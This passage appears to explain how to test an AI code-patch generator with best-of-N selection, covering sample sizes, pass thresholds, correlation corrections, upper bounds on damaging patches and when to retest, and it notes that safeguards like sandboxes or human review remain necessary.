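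For the pilot, the company removes duplicate reports, draws 700 at random and sets aside 600. It generates 32 patches for each of the other 100 and labels all 3,200 with thorough tests that the selector doesn't use. People check a random sample of the labels. The company can then compare judges, thresholds and values of N on the same patches. If N = 4 does as well as N = 16, it can use N = 4. Otherwise it settles on N = 16 and makes no further changes to the generator, prompt, settings or selector.

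The system handles each of the 600 untouched reports in the final set once. It generates 9,600 patches but selects at most 600 winners. Reviewers label each winner and the first patch generated for the same report, without knowing which is which, so they assign at most 1,200 labels. The labels on the first patches give the single-sample accuracy for comparison.

The first statement passes if at least 497 of the 600 requests get a correct patch. A system with a true success rate of exactly 80% would reach that number less than 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 85% would reach it about 94% of the time. The second statement passes if at most one patch is damaging. The upper bound on the rate of damaging patches is 0.5% with none, about 0.8% with one, and just over 1% with two, which is too high for the statement to pass.

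These bounds require the reports to be independent. If they came from only 60 code repositories, ten from each, failures might cluster by repository. The formula that converted Kohli's nine judges into about two votes gives a rough correction. With a correlation of 0.1 between reports from the same repository, 600 reports are equivalent to 600/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 316, independent ones, and the bound when no damaging patches are found rises to about 0.95%. Drawing reports from more repositories would avoid most of this loss.

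Even the 0.5% bound allows 5,000 damaging patches in a million requests. Reviewers would have to label three million winners, chosen from 48 million patches, to lower the bound to one in a million. The company can't establish that bound by testing, so it still needs a sandbox, restricted permissions or human review before a patch goes live. Forecasts from near-failures could reveal a problem early, but a reassuring forecast would not justify removing those safeguards.

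**When to test again.** The required work depends on what changes:

| Change | Work required |
|---|---|
| New generator, prompt, settings, selector or N | A new final test on fresh reports, and a new pilot if the selector or its threshold may no longer suit |
| A new programming language or much longer files | Labelled reports of the new kind |
| A software update that breaks old patches | New labels for the stored winners |
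| Changes made in response to the final results | A new final set |
| More requests of the same kind | No new test, but a new calculation of expected failures |

If accuracy falls after release and both the model and the requests have changed, running the old and new models on both old and new requests can separate the causes. Growth in use alone doesn't change the failure rate, but at ten million requests, the 0.5% bound means up to 50,000 damaging patches, so the company has to decide again whether its other safeguards are strong enough.
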